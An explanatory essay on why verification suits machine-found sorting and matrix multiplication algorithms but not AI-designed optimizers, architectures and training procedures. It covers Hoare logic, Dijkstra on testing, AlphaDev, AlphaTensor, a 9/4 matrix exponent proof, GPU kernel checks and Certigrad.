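# Why machine-designed optimizers, architectures and training procedures lack the exact specifications that verification needs

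## What a specification is and what a checker does with it

In computer science, a specification is a statement of what a program must do, exact enough that anyone can use it to judge whether a given program is correct. Verification means showing, by proof or by checking every case, that a program meets its specification. Both ideas date from when people wrote every program by hand. They matter more now that automated searches and AI systems write programs too, because these programs often come with no explanation of why they work.

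The missing explanation does little harm for some programs. People trust sorting routines and matrix multiplication schemes found by computers because they could check them. But AI systems now also design components used to train other AI systems, and it is much less clear what a checker would check in those.

### Preconditions and postconditions

A sorting program takes a list of numbers and should return the same numbers in ascending order. Its specification consists of a precondition, which is a condition on the input, and a postcondition, which is a condition on the output. The precondition is that the input is a finite list of values, any two of which the program can compare. This excludes lists containing "not a number", a value in ordinary computer arithmetic that is neither less than, equal to nor greater than anything, because such lists have no ascending order. The postcondition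 in *Insertion Sort*, a teaching text from Princeton, has two clauses: the output must be in order, and it must be a rearrangement of the input.

The clause about rearrangement is easy to forget. A program that ignores its input and writes a row of zeros satisfies the ordering clause, since 0, 0, 0 is in order. So does a program that drops duplicates and turns 3, 1, 3 into 1, 3. A program that returns the list unchanged satisfies the rearrangement clause but fails the ordering clause unless the list was already in order. For any list of numbers, exactly one output satisfies both clauses.

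Hoare's 1969 paper *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming* introduced the usual notation, P {Q} R, which means that if P is true before program Q starts, R will be true when it finishes. Hoare's worked example divides x by y through repeated subtraction. The program sets the remainder r to x and the quotient q to 0. While r is at least y, it subtracts y from r and adds 1 to q. Dividing 7 by 2 takes r through 7, 5, 3 and 1 and leaves q at 3. The postcondition, R, is that x = r + y × q and r is smaller than y.

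The proof takes a few lines and doesn't require testing any pairs of numbers. The equation holds at the start because x = x + y × 0. Each pass subtracts y from r and adds y to y × q, so the equation still holds afterwards. The loop stops only when r is smaller than y.

Hoare also drew the practical conclusion that one can always replace a subroutine in a large program with another that satisfies the same criterion of correctness. It doesn't matter where the replacement came from, which is the whole basis for trusting a sorting routine that a machine found.

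### Sampled tests, complete checks and proofs

The easiest way to check a program is to run it on some inputs and look at the results. Dijkstra (1970), in *Notes on Structured Programming*, showed the limits of this using a circuit at his university that multiplied two 27-bit integers. There are 2^54 possible pairs, about 18 quadrillion, and at some tens of microseconds each, trying them all would have taken more than 10,000 years. Any feasible sample therefore covers practically none of them and may miss whole classes of awkward cases. Dijkstra concluded that testing can be used to show the presence of bugs, "but never to show their ...".

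If a program correctly handles all 3,000 inputs that a tester draws at random, the tester can still say with 95% confidence that it would fail on fewer than about one in a thousand inputs drawn in the same way. The sample doesn't give a failure rate for inputs that arrive some other way.

A complete check runs the program on every input that the precondition allows. Where that is feasible, it establishes correctness as firmly as a proof does, so Dijkstra's remark has exceptions. The essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* lists some of them. One combines proof and testing by proving that the inputs fall into classes whose members all succeed or fail together, and then testing one member of each class. What is feasible also depends on the hardware. A thousand processor cores, each doing a billion multiplications a second, would check Dijkstra's 2^54 pairs in about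 five hours. For a 64-bit multiplier, which has 2^128 pairs, the same cores would need about 10^19 years.

Proof is the only one of these methods that can cover infinitely many inputs. But as Dijkstra stressed, the prover can't treat the program as a black box. The prover has to reason about the program's structure, the way Hoare reasoned about the loop. Doing this by hand is tedious and prone to mistakes, so people increasingly write proofs in a language such as Lean, in which a computer checks every step.

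AI systems can now write such proofs. In *Lean*, De Moura (2026) describes how a general-purpose AI with no special training in theorem proving translated the compression library zlib into Lean. The translated code passed the library's test suite, and the AI then proved the code correct for every possible input.

### A true proof of the wrong thing

Hoare's division program has a flaw that the proof above does not rule out. The precondition allows any non-negative integers, so y may be 0, in which case the loop subtracts zero forever. The theorem is still true because it only covers what holds if the program finishes. Hoare acknowledged this, calling the condition necessary but not sufficient for correctness. The fix is to require that y be greater than 0 and to prove separately that the loop ends.

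Specifications can also be wrong by being too strict. The essay on testing contains an accidental example, a function that returns the element just before x in a list, or the last element if x comes first. The essay's condition was that if the returned value equals the last element, then x must be first. In the list a, r, x, r, the correct answer is r, which equals the last element even though x is not first. The condition therefore rejects a correct program, which the author noticed only while checking the essay for errors.

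A specification that is too strong is less dangerous than one that is too weak, because the proof fails and somebody looks for the reason. When a specification is too weak, a wrong program can pass unnoticed. For example, if a specification for sorting requires the output to be in order but doesn't require it to be a rearrangement of the input, a program that writes only zeros would pass with a valid proof.

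The standard defence against a wrong specification is to write it in more than one way. *Insertion Sort* defines "in order" first by comparing neighbours and then by comparing any two positions in the list, and asks the student to prove that the definitions agree. This raises confidence, but as *Insertion Sort* acknowledges, nobody can prove that a specification is the right one. A checker cannot examine the step from what people want to a formal statement of it.

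### Trust without understanding

Within those limits, a check requires surprisingly little human understanding. In an early case, the Fields medallist Peter Scholze still had small doubts about the proof of one of his theorems. According to slides from Lean (2026), a team led by Johan Commelin verified and simplified the argument in Lean without fully understanding it.

November 2026 brought a far more extreme one. Levent Alpöge released an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, as 17 million lines of Lean. The next day the maintainers and users of Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified it as correct. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) bases the verdict on four findings:

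- The formal statement of the hypothesis, already in Mathlib and vetted by experts, is the right one.
- The code compiles.
- What the code proves is exactly that statement, as two independent comparison tools confirmed.
- Several separately written proof checkers accept the proof.

None of this required anyone to follow the ideas. The communities wrote that they looked forward to the work of explaining them.

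We call this kind of trust *verification-only assurance*. It rests on checking a thing, without understanding why it works. It still requires human judgment, but people have less to judge. They must read the statement, which is short, and have grounds to trust the checker.

Those grounds weakened somewhat in 2026. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) recounts that AI models became good at finding bugs, and that people then found a burst of them in Lean's kernel, the small program that makes the final check of every proof, and in other checkers. One remedy was to use several different checkers, since a bug in one is unlikely to recur in another. The other was to verify the checkers. Breitner's own checker comes with a formal proof that it can't accept a false theorem. It and another checker, nanoda, were among those that accepted the Riemann proof. According to the log in *Verification files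 for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026), nanoda took about 28 minutes to check the full export.

### When nobody can recognise the right answer

All of this assumes that somebody can tell a right output from a wrong one. Software testers call a means of doing this a test oracle, and they call the difficulty of obtaining one the oracle problem. In her classic paper *On Testing Non-Testable Programs* (1982), Elaine Weyuker counted a program as non-testable if no oracle for it exists, or if working out the correct output is too hard in practice. The obvious examples are programs that people write to find an answer they don't already have.

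Where a formal specification exists, a tool can check a program's outputs against the postcondition. Barr, Harman and colleagues note in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* that practitioners seldom write one. Without it, testers often have only a partial oracle, which can judge some of the program's behaviour but not all of it. For example, a tester who does not know the sine of 1.234 still knows that sin(π − x) must equal sin(x), and can compare the two outputs. If they differ, the program has a fault, but agreement is weak evidence that it is correct, since a program that returns 0 for every input would also pass. Barr and colleagues define a "ground truth" oracle that always gives the right answer, but say that nobody can have one outside trivial cases.

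### The parts of a training run

A neural network is a formula with adjustable numbers, called weights, and training is the search for good values for them. The smallest possible network has one weight, w, and outputs w × x. Suppose the data contain the input 2 with the right answer 6, and w starts at 1. The output is 2, which is off by 4, and squaring that error gives a loss of 16. The gradient, the rate at which the loss changes as w changes, is −16, so raising w will lower the loss. Subtracting 0.05 times the gradient from w gives 1.8. The output is now 3.6 and the loss is 5.76. Further steps move w towards 3.

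```
example --> architecture + weights --> output --> objective --> loss
                     ^                                           |
                     |                                           v
                     +---------- optimizer <---------------- gradient
```

The *architecture* is the layout of operations, fixed before the network learns any weights. Here it is "multiply x by w"; in a large language model it is a stack of layers with billions of weights. The *training objective* is the quantity that training is meant to reduce, here the squared miss. The *optimizer* is the rule that turns gradients into changes to the weights, here "subtract 0.05 times the gradient". The *training procedure* covers which examples go in and in what order, how many steps the loop runs, whether the 0.05 shrinks along the way, and whether another stage with a different objective follows.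 Each of these is a learning component, meaning a part of what produces a trained model.

People train a network to do well on inputs it wasn't trained on, not to get the answer 6 for an example whose answer they already knew. There is no list of correct weights to compare the result with, so a training program is non-testable in Weyuker's sense.

### Three tests of an exact specification

Whether a condition can do for a learning component what the sorting specification does for a sorting routine comes down to three tests.

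1. *Free of data*: people can state the condition without reference to particular data. "The output is in order" qualifies. "The model labels 90% of these 10,000 photographs correctly" does not.
2. *Checkable*: anyone can check any candidate against it. No single method settles every program automatically, and a proof may be hard to find. But each candidate must definitely meet the condition or fail it, and a computer must be able to check a proof that somebody offers.
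3. *Sufficient*: meeting the condition is enough for the intended use.

Sorting passes all three. If the user also needs speed, the specification can include a limit on the number of comparisons, which is just as exact.

Compression is harder to specify. One requirement is that decompressing a compressed file must return the original, byte for byte. This can be checked, and it can be stated without reference to any particular data, but a program that copies its input unchanged also meets it. The specification can't also require every file to come out smaller, because there are 2^n files of n bits and only 2^n − 1 shorter ones, so no lossless method can shrink them all. How good a compressor is therefore depends on the files people actually have. Even for classical programs, an exact specification may cover one wanted property and miss another.

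The argument about learning components is that they are in this position for nearly everything people want from them. A machine-designed sorting routine has a specification that passes all three tests, so checking the routine against it is enough. People want an optimizer, an architecture or a training procedure to produce models that do well on future tasks, and nobody has a condition for that which passes all three tests. Developers accept such a component because it did well on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Verification alone therefore gives much weaker assurance for AI-designed learning components than for classical algorithms.

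The conclusion would be weaker if important parts of a training system had exact specifications, if the existing theorems about optimizers and architectures covered more than they seem to, or if a benchmark score were stronger evidence than Dijkstra thought a sample could be. A separate doubt is that optimizers designed by people never had exact specifications either, so when a machine takes over the design, we may lose the designer's understanding rather than the check.

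## How machine-found sorting and matrix multiplication algorithms are checked

Verification alone works well as assurance for sorting and matrix multiplication algorithms. AI systems have found algorithms of both kinds that beat the best human designs, and a short calculation can show whether such an algorithm is correct on infinitely many inputs. Claims about speed from the same projects rest on a different kind of evidence.

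### AlphaDev's sorting programs

Software libraries sort long lists by breaking them into short ones, so routines that sort three, four or five elements run constantly. *Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning* (Mankowitz, Michi and colleagues, 2023) describes AlphaDev, a Google DeepMind system that searches for faster versions of these routines. AlphaDev writes them in assembly language, the basic instructions a processor carries out.

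AlphaDev searches for a program by playing a single-player game. It starts with an empty program and adds one instruction at a time. After each instruction, the game runs the program on test lists and compares the outputs with the sorted lists. The score rewards correct outputs and penalises either the program's length or its running time. A neural network trained on earlier games guides the choice of instructions.

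AlphaDev sorted three elements in 17 instructions, compared with 18 for the best human program. It matched the human record of 28 instructions for four elements, and sorted five in 42, compared with 46. C++ versions of the routines were added to the standard library of LLVM, a widely used set of programming tools. The researchers estimate that they run trillions of times a day.

One saving is in the part of the usual program for sorting three elements that computes the smallest of the values A, B and C. An earlier step has already put B and C in order, so B is never larger than C. The program only needs to find the smaller of A and B, which saves one instruction. On its own, the shortened fragment would be wrong, since it would lose the 1 from the input 2, 3, 1. In the full program, the earlier step would already have swapped the 3 and the 1.

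The researchers ran an older search method, which makes random edits to a program, with the same correctness test. It went through as many as 31 trillion programs, while AlphaDev needed at most 12 million. Despite this difference in efficiency, a program that passes the test is equally correct whichever search produced it.

### Why a few test lists are enough

There are 2^96 possible lists of three 32-bit integers, far too many to try. For a three-element sort, AlphaDev's test needs only 13.

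The programs for lists of a fixed length do no arithmetic. They only compare values and copy them, sometimes depending on the result of the last comparison. Because the lists 20, 5, 11 and 3, 1, 2 both have the largest number first and the smallest second, a program makes exactly the same moves on each, and if it sorts one it also sorts the other.

Three different numbers can come in six orders. Ties add seven more patterns. Any of the three pairs can be equal, with the third number larger or smaller, or all three can be equal. Ties need their own tests because "copy if less" and "copy if less or equal" treat them differently.

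The number of patterns grows quickly with the length of the list, as the supplement by Mankowitz and colleagues sets out:

| Elements | Orders without ties | Orders with ties | Lists of zeros and ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 13 | 8 |
| 4 | 24 | 75 | 16 |
| 5 | 120 | 541 | 32 |
| 6 | 720 | 4,683 | 64 |
| 7 | 5,040 | 47,293 | 128 |
| 8 | 40,320 | 545,835 | 256 |

Testing a sorting program on every possible ordering of its inputs, including ties, is a complete check, but the game repeats it after every instruction. This slowed training considerably at six elements and became impractical beyond that. Testing only the lists of zeros and ones in the table's last column would make the check faster, if those lists are enough.

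A sorting network is a fixed sequence of comparators, each of which takes two values and swaps them if they are out of order. By a theorem called the zero-one principle, a network that sorts every list of zeros and ones sorts every list of numbers, so testing it on every list of zeros and ones of its input length is enough to prove it correct.

A sorting network that fails on some list of numbers also fails on some list of zeros and ones. Suppose a network wrongly puts a 7 before a 4. If we replace every input number that is at least 7 with 1, and every smaller number with 0, we get a list of zeros and ones. A comparator only picks out the smaller and the larger of two values, so replacing the numbers before the comparator gives the same result as replacing them afterwards. On the new list, the network therefore puts a 1 before a 0.

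The zero-one principle does not hold for assembly programs in general, because a conditional copy can move values other than the two the program has just compared. Mankowitz and colleagues give a 26-instruction program that sorts all 16 lists of four zeros and ones but fails on 4, 3, 2, 1. It returns 2, 2, 3, 4, which is in ascending order but not a rearrangement of the input.

The fault is that the program puts the third number first in the output whenever that number is smaller than the larger of the second and fourth. This is safe if the list has only zeros and ones, since a number smaller than another must be 0. But given 4, 3, 2, 1, the program puts 2 first because it is smaller than 3, even though the list also contains a 1.

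The researchers repaired the principle by restricting which programs it covers. Their Assembly Zero-One Principle holds if every conditional copy involves only values within the range of the two values last compared. The faulty program breaks this rule because, after comparing 2 with 3, it reaches a conditional copy that involves the 1.

Checking the rule would mean running all the lists again, so they proved a second theorem that needs only lists of zeros and ones. On each of these lists, whenever the two compared values are equal, the value to copy and the value it would overwrite must both equal them too. A program that passes this test and sorts the lists of zeros and ones is correct on every list. That cuts the test from 4,683 lists to 64 for six elements, and from 47,293 to 128 for seven. The restriction may exclude some good programs, but AlphaDev still beat the human records for six,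 seven and eight elements, by three, two and one instructions.

Because of the theorem, the 64 test lists amount to a proof rather than a sample with all the weaknesses that Dijkstra described.

### Matrix multiplication as 64 equations

A matrix is a rectangular grid of numbers. If we number the entries of a 2×2 matrix A from a1 to a4, reading along the rows, and do the same for B and their product C, then the top left entry of C is c1 = a1b1 + a2b3. Each of the other three entries is also a sum of two products, so the standard method takes eight multiplications.

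In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to do it with seven:

```
m1 = (a1 + a4)(b1 + b4)        c1 = m1 + m4 - m5 + m7
m2 = (a3 + a4) b1              c2 = m3 + m5
m3 = a1 (b2 - b4)              c3 = m2 + m4
m4 = a4 (b3 - b1)              c4 = m1 - m2 + m3 + m6
m5 = (a1 + a2) b4
m6 = (a3 - a1)(b1 + b2)
m7 = (a2 - a4)(b3 + b4)
```

These formulas aren't obviously right, but they can be checked mechanically. There are 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 ways to choose one a, one b and one c. For each choice, write 1 if the product of that a and that b belongs in that c, and 0 if it doesn't. The results form a three-dimensional array, or tensor, T, with eight ones and 56 zeros. T is the same for every pair of 2×2 matrices.

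Each of Strassen's products also gives a tensor. For m7, the coefficients of the a's are u = (0, 1, 0, −1) and those of the b's are v = (0, 0, 1, 1). The product goes only into c1, so w = (1, 0, 0, 0). Multiplying one number from each list gives an entry of the tensor, which mathematicians call a rank-one term. The algorithm is correct if its R rank-one terms, here seven, add up to T:

T = u₁⊗v₁⊗w₁ + u₂⊗v₂⊗w₂ + … + u_R⊗v_R⊗w_R

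The entry for a2, b3 and c1 should be 1. Only m5 and m7 contain a2, and m5 does not contain b3, so only m7 contributes to the entry. Its contribution is 1 × 1 × 1 = 1, which gives the correct total.

The entry for a4, b4 and c1 should be 0, because a4b4 is not part of c1. m1 contributes 1 × 1 × 1 = 1, m7 contributes −1 × 1 × 1 = −1, and the other five contribute 0, so the total is 0. The remaining 62 entries are checked the same way. Once all 64 match, Strassen's method is correct for every pair of 2×2 matrices, because each entry of C then contains exactly the products it should.

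The method also works when the a's and b's are themselves matrices. It can multiply two 4×4 matrices, each treated as a 2×2 grid of 2×2 blocks, using 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications, compared with 64 for the standard method. Applied repeatedly, it multiplies N×N matrices in about N^2.81 steps for large N, where 2.81 is the base-2 logarithm of 7.

### AlphaTensor and AlphaEvolve

Fawzi, Balog and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering faster matrix multiplication algorithms with reinforcement learning*, turned this identity into a game for an earlier DeepMind system, AlphaTensor. The game starts with T. At each move, AlphaTensor chooses u, v and w and subtracts their rank-one term. If it reaches the zero tensor, the subtracted terms add up to T and therefore give a correct algorithm, with one multiplication per move.

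Finding a short sequence of moves is very hard because, for most interesting sizes, there are more than a trillion possible moves at each turn. Checking a finished sequence is simpler. For 4×4 matrices, the tensor has 16 × 16 × 16 = 4,096 entries, and the checker adds up a few dozen numbers for each.

AlphaTensor found an algorithm that multiplies 4×4 matrices with 47 multiplications, two fewer than Strassen's. But it works only in arithmetic modulo 2, where the only numbers are 0 and 1 and 1 + 1 = 0. An algorithm can pass a check modulo 2 and still be wrong for real numbers, because an even error, such as getting 2 where the answer should be 0, counts as zero modulo 2. The specification therefore has to include the kind of arithmetic.

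In ordinary arithmetic, AlphaTensor found more than 14,000 essentially different ways to multiply two 4×4 matrices with 49 multiplications, but none with fewer. It beat the previous record for some other sizes, such as a 4×5 matrix times a 5×5 matrix, where it reduced the number of multiplications from 80 to 76.

Three years later, DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, a language-model agent that improves programs by evolutionary search, reduced the number of multiplications needed for 4×4 matrices of complex numbers to 48. A post in the Zulip Chat Archive (2025), a record of discussions among Lean users, quotes the announcement. Outsiders could check the result themselves. Another post in the archive reports that expanding the new formula with a symbolic algebra program showed that it matched the ordinary matrix product exactly.

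Even random testing would have been strong evidence here. If the formula were wrong, the difference between its output and the true product would be a nonzero polynomial of degree 2, and such a polynomial equals zero at only a small share of points. The formula therefore couldn't have the kind of rare fault that worried Dijkstra, which appears on only a few inputs. If a tester filled the matrices with random whole numbers from 1 to 1,000,000 and calculated exactly, a wrong formula would pass a single test with a probability of at most two in a million.

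### The exact exponent

AlphaTensor and AlphaEvolve improved particular algorithms, but neither could show that no better one exists. For very large matrices, a theorem now establishes how much algorithms can improve.

The exponent of matrix multiplication, written ω, describes how fast the number of arithmetic operations needed to multiply two n × n matrices must grow with n. It is the greatest lower bound of the powers ρ for which some algorithm needs at most a constant times n^ρ operations. It can't be below 2, because the product has n² entries. Strassen's method gave an upper bound below 2.81, and later work lowered the bound to about 2.3713. Many researchers expected ω to be 2.

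In October 2026 OpenAI released a proof, found by an unreleased model, that the matrix multiplication exponent ω is at most 9/4 for complex numbers. *Multiplying matrices via polynomials* (Amanov, van den Berg and Zuiddam, 2026) explains the proof and extends it to every field, meaning every number system in which one can add, subtract, multiply and divide. The proof starts from a way to multiply polynomials using fewer multiplications than the term-by-term method. For example, the product of p + qt and r + st is a quadratic, which its values at three points determine. Each value takes one multiplication, so three are enough, compared with four term by term. In general, polynomials with a and b coefficients need only a + b − 1 multiplications instead of a × b. The proof carries this saving over to matrices through a series of steps that extract one calculation from another.

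OpenAI's argument showed that fast algorithms exist without constructing any. In this case, people took only weeks to understand the argument and construct explicit algorithms. *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (2026) gives a recursive one whose exponent can be made arbitrarily close to 9/4. Shpilka (2026) presents another in *Exposition of OpenAI's Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)*, and *Tensor value and the 9/4 bound for matrix multiplication* (2026) simplifies the proof.

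On November 24 OpenAI proved the other half, that ω can't be less than 9/4. This kind of statement is much harder to prove, because it has to rule out every algorithm, including those nobody has thought of. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) outlines the argument. If an algorithm beat 9/4, one could use it to repeatedly shrink a certain kind of network that tests whether the items in a list are all different, until the network was smaller than a separate theorem allows.

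The complexity theorist Scott Aaronson had not expected a proof of any bound above 2 to be much easier than settling P versus NP, the field's most famous open problem. Aaronson (2026) adds in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* that understanding the new proofs may take years, but that he now assumes those coming directly from OpenAI or Anthropic are correct unless there is evidence otherwise.

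The Lean proofs cover the main result but not everything in the manuscripts. *What the Machine Invented* (2026) lists a formal proof of October's upper bound over the complex numbers. According to Maier, the formal statement of November's result is short and readable. It concerns programs that add, subtract and multiply in a fixed order, counting each operation as one unit. Their outputs must equal the matrix product as an exact identity. The theorem is that the exponent for these programs is 9/4 over every field.

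The manuscript also allows division, which the formal version leaves out. This makes little difference to the exponent, because Strassen showed in 1973 that divisions can't improve it over infinite fields. The formal version also omits the manuscript's lower bound for each matrix size, which is n^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions for two n×n matrices. For 4×4 matrices the bound is 12, so it doesn't rule out algorithms that use far fewer multiplications than AlphaEvolve's 48.

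When Maier wrote on November 30, nobody had reported an independent run of the formal proof. Within a week, the website Go Check Yourself rebuilt all 257,771 lines and ran two proof checkers on them, including nanoda, which was also used on the Riemann proof. Both checkers accepted the formal proof, according to *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (2026).

Whether a result has been formalized matters in practice. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue of part of the October release, quotes OpenAI's warning that some of the unformalized results "could have issues". Maier reports that OpenAI withdrew three unformalized manuscripts in algebraic geometry that month because of a sign error.

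Even a complete proof that ω is 9/4 isn't enough to determine which program to run, because the exponent describes growth and ignores constant factors. An algorithm that takes 1,000 × n^2.25 steps is faster than one that takes n³ only when n is above 10,000. If the constant is a million, n has to exceed 100 million. The October proof didn't include a matrix size at which its method would be competitive.

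### Rounding errors and untested inputs

AlphaTensor's identities hold for exact numbers, but computers usually round to about 16 significant digits, which can make an algebraically correct algorithm give a wrong answer. Strassen's method, for example, computes the entry c2 of the product as a1(b2 − b4) + (a1 + a2)b4. If a1 and b2 are 1, a2 is 0 and b4 is 10^17, the standard method computes a1b2 + a2b4 and gets the right answer, 1. Strassen's method first computes 1 − 10^17, which the computer rounds to −10^17, then adds 10^17 and returns 0.

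The theorem assumes exact arithmetic, so anyone who uses the algorithm with rounded numbers needs a second theorem that bounds the errors. Numerical analysts can prove such theorems, so this gap in the specification can be filled.

The AlphaDev project had a different kind of gap. Besides sorting, the researchers used AlphaDev to speed up a routine that decodes VarInts, a compact way of storing whole numbers. The first bit of each byte shows whether another byte follows, and the other seven hold part of the number, with the lowest seven bits in the first byte. For example, 300 is stored as 10101100 00000010. Dropping the first bit of each byte and swapping the two remaining groups gives 0000010 0101100, which is 300 in binary.

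AlphaDev's decoding routine was about three times as fast as the human-written one for single values. The researchers rewarded AlphaDev for correctly decoding a set of 80 inputs that covered common uses. These inputs are only a sample of the possible ones, because the routine does arithmetic on the values, and so the argument that made 13 lists enough for sorting doesn't apply.

But decoding does have an exact specification. The routine reads at most five bytes, and five bytes have 2^40 possible values, about 1.1 trillion. At 100 million a second, a computer could check them all in about three hours. That is far too slow to repeat during a search but practical for a finished program, so the finished program could be checked on far more than the 80 inputs used in the search.

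### Measured speed

A program's length can be specified as exactly as its correctness. For sorting three elements, the researchers proved that no program shorter than 17 instructions works. The search covered about 10^32 candidates and took more than three days, even with shortcuts. But users care about running time, which can only be measured.

For each timing measurement, the AlphaDev researchers ran a program on 10,000 random inputs. They spread the measurements over ten machines during training and over 100 for the final comparison. They reported the fifth percentile instead of the average because they assumed that most disturbances, such as other programs running on the same machine, only slow a program down. On this measure, AlphaDev's routine for lists of up to five elements was about 6% faster than the human one.

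For some tasks the researchers used program length as a proxy for running time. In the supplement's test of this proxy, the correlation between length and running time was 1.00 for three elements and at least 0.98 for sizes up to seven. Those programs have no branches, so the processor executes every instruction on every run, and fewer instructions take less time.

A routine that accepts lists of varying lengths has to branch, so each run uses only some of the instructions. The correlation between program length and running time fell to 0.65 for lists of up to three elements and −0.02 for up to four. For up to five it was −0.68, so longer programs tended to be faster. Searching for the shortest program would have tended to favor slower ones, so the researchers had AlphaDev optimize for running time instead. In a separate programming problem, AlphaDev replaced slow multiplications with additions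 and subtractions, which made its solution longer than the human one (29 instructions versus 13) but faster.

Measured speed also depends on the machine and the data. With AlphaDev's routines, LLVM's library sorted five 32-bit integers in 61% to 71% less time, depending on the processor. Sorting 262,144 such integers took 1.7% less time on an ARM processor and about 1% less on an Intel one, with no clear difference on an AMD one. For 262,144 floating-point numbers, the new version was 1.2% slower on the Intel processor. "Faster" therefore fails the first test of an exact specification, because the claim is incomplete unless it names the data and the machine.

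Misleading timings don't make the sorted lists wrong, because the check for correctness didn't depend on the timings. The program still returns the right list but takes longer to do it. If a new routine in an ordinary library turns out to be slow on some future processor, the maintainers can restore the old one, and the lists already sorted will still be correct. The exception is software with a deadline, such as a controller that has to react within a millisecond, because a late answer counts as an error. Engineers then need a proven limit on the running time, not just an average.

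## Which parts of a training system can be specified exactly

Several parts of a training system have specifications as exact as the one for sorting. Each must reproduce something people have already defined, such as the output of a slower program or the derivative of a formula. Researchers have written machine-checked proofs for some of these parts, and AI systems have begun to write them too.

### Fast kernels and slow references

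Most of a neural network's computing time goes to a few operations on large grids of numbers, such as matrix multiplication. A kernel is a program that carries out one of these operations on a graphics processor (GPU). A simple kernel may take ten lines of code. A fast one divides the work among thousands of threads and can be very hard to follow, but its specification is short: it must compute the same function as the simple one.

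For example, language models use an operation called attention to combine information from earlier words. Each earlier word has a score s and a value, and attention computes the average of the values, weighted by e^s. If three words have weights of 1, 2 and 5 and values of 10, 20 and 30, the average is (10 + 40 + 150) / (1 + 2 + 5) = 25. FlashAttention, a widely used fast method, processes the words in blocks so that it never stores the whole table of scores. After the first two words, its running totals are 50 for the numerator and 3 for the denominator. The third word adds 150 and 5, which gives 200 / 8 = 25 again.

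*TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026), a framework for writing neural networks in Lean, contains equality theorems relating methods of this kind to ordinary attention. The theorems are about the formulas and don't cover the GPU code.

On a real processor the two methods can give slightly different results, because rounding depends on the order of the additions. Some kernels also give different results on repeated runs because their threads finish in a different order each time. A test therefore has to allow some tolerance, but it will reject correct kernels if the tolerance is too small and miss bugs if it is too large.

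According to *RESOLVE* (2026), developers mostly validate a kernel by comparing its outputs with those of a trusted reference on representative inputs. As Dijkstra pointed out, testing cannot show that a program has no bugs, and an automated search for fast kernels may select ones that fail on untested inputs. A proof could cover every input, but verifying optimized production kernels directly remains impractical because GPUs change faster than anyone can formalize them.

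*RESOLVE* avoids this problem by having AI agents write less parallel versions of the kernel and the reference. Each simplified version must match its original bit for bit in tests, so the tests need no error tolerance. A formal proof then compares the simplified versions with each other. The tests still cover only a sample of inputs, but they no longer have to distinguish a small bug from a rounding error.

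In another approach, described in *Source-to-Source Transformations for GPU Code Generation* (2026), the programmer proves a simple program for an ordinary processor correct, then turns it into a fast GPU kernel through steps that preserve the proof. The fast code then needs no separate verification. Other work, such as *Formalizing PTX in Lean to Prove GPU Kernel Correctness* (2026), deals with lower-level code in PTX, the assembly-like language of Nvidia's GPUs.

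The obstacles here are practical. A kernel has a specification that passes all three tests from the first section, except for its speed, which people still have to measure. Someone who wants to make training faster without changing anything else needs no further specification.

### Correct and unbiased gradients

The specification for backpropagation is that it must return the derivative of the loss for any network, weights and data. It finds this derivative, the gradient, by working backwards through the calculation and multiplying derivatives. For example, the one-weight network from the first section has a loss of (2w − 6)². When w is 1, the output is 4 too low, so the loss changes at a rate of 2 × (−4) = −8 as the output changes. The output changes at a rate of 2 as w changes, so the gradient is −8 × 2 = −16.

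Suppose a programmer forgets the factor of 2 that comes from squaring. The program then returns −8. Every gradient is half its correct size, so w still moves towards 3, but more slowly. Because the loss keeps falling, someone watching it would have little reason to suspect a bug.

Selsam, Liang and Dill (2017), in *Developing Bug-Free Machine Learning Systems With Formal Mathematics*, argued that this problem is general. Noisy data, a badly chosen model or numerical instability can cause the same symptoms as a programming error, so developers tend to blame those other causes first. Their example is a model whose loss kept diverging during training in Theano, an older framework. The Theano team agreed that a bug was the most likely cause only after experiments and comparisons with other systems.

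Training programs usually estimate the gradient from a random sample. The estimate should be unbiased, meaning that its average over the random choices equals the true gradient. If we add a second example, with input 1 and right answer 1, its gradient at w = 1 is 0, so the gradient of the average loss is −8. A program that picks one of the two examples with equal probability gets −16 or 0, which averages −8, so its estimate is unbiased. If it picked the first example twice as often as the second, the average would be about −10.7, and the estimate would be biased.

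This condition is exact, but meeting it doesn't guarantee that training works. A program could flip a coin and add either 1,000 or −1,000 to each estimate. The average would still be −8, but w would jump around wildly.

### What Certigrad's theorem covers

Selsam and colleagues wrote a training system called Certigrad in an early version of Lean, along with a proof that its gradients are unbiased. Certigrad handles models with random steps inside them. The loss of such a model is an average over the random choices, and the theorem is:

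E[ bprop(g, θ, X) ] = ∇θ E[ cost(g, X) ]

Here g is the model, θ is its weights, and X is the values the model computes on one random run. E is the average over such runs, and ∇θ is the gradient with respect to the weights. The left side is the average result of backpropagation, and the right side is the true gradient of the average loss.

The theorem mentions no dataset. It holds for every model that someone can build from Certigrad's operations, provided that the model meets four preconditions:

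- It is well formed, which means among other things that every step has its own name and every cost is a single number.
- The necessary derivatives exist, whatever the random choices turn out to be.
- The necessary averages exist.
- Taking the gradient of an average gives the same result as averaging the gradients.

The researchers hadn't written down any of these at the start. They found the first two when they couldn't complete the proof without them, and the others later, when they corrected the mathematical facts they had told Lean to assume. A single false assumption can make every proof worthless. For example, if x/x = 1 held even for x = 0, then 0 = 0 × (0/0) = (0 × 0)/0 = 0/0 = 1.

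The paper also shows how a failed proof can expose a bug. Suppose a programmer writes the derivative of log(1 + e^x) as 1 / (1 + e^x) instead of e^x / (1 + e^x). A test at x = 0 would miss the error, since both formulas give ½ there. In Lean, the attempted proof stops at the goal 1 / (1 + e^x) = e^x / (1 + e^x), which is false in general and shows the correct derivative on the right-hand side. The researchers found two real errors this way in the faster version of their backpropagation code.

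Certigrad's theorem assumes exact real numbers, while the program runs on rounded ones. It also assumes that Eigen, the outside library that does the matrix arithmetic, works as the proof describes. The theorem covers the gradient but not what the optimizer does with it.

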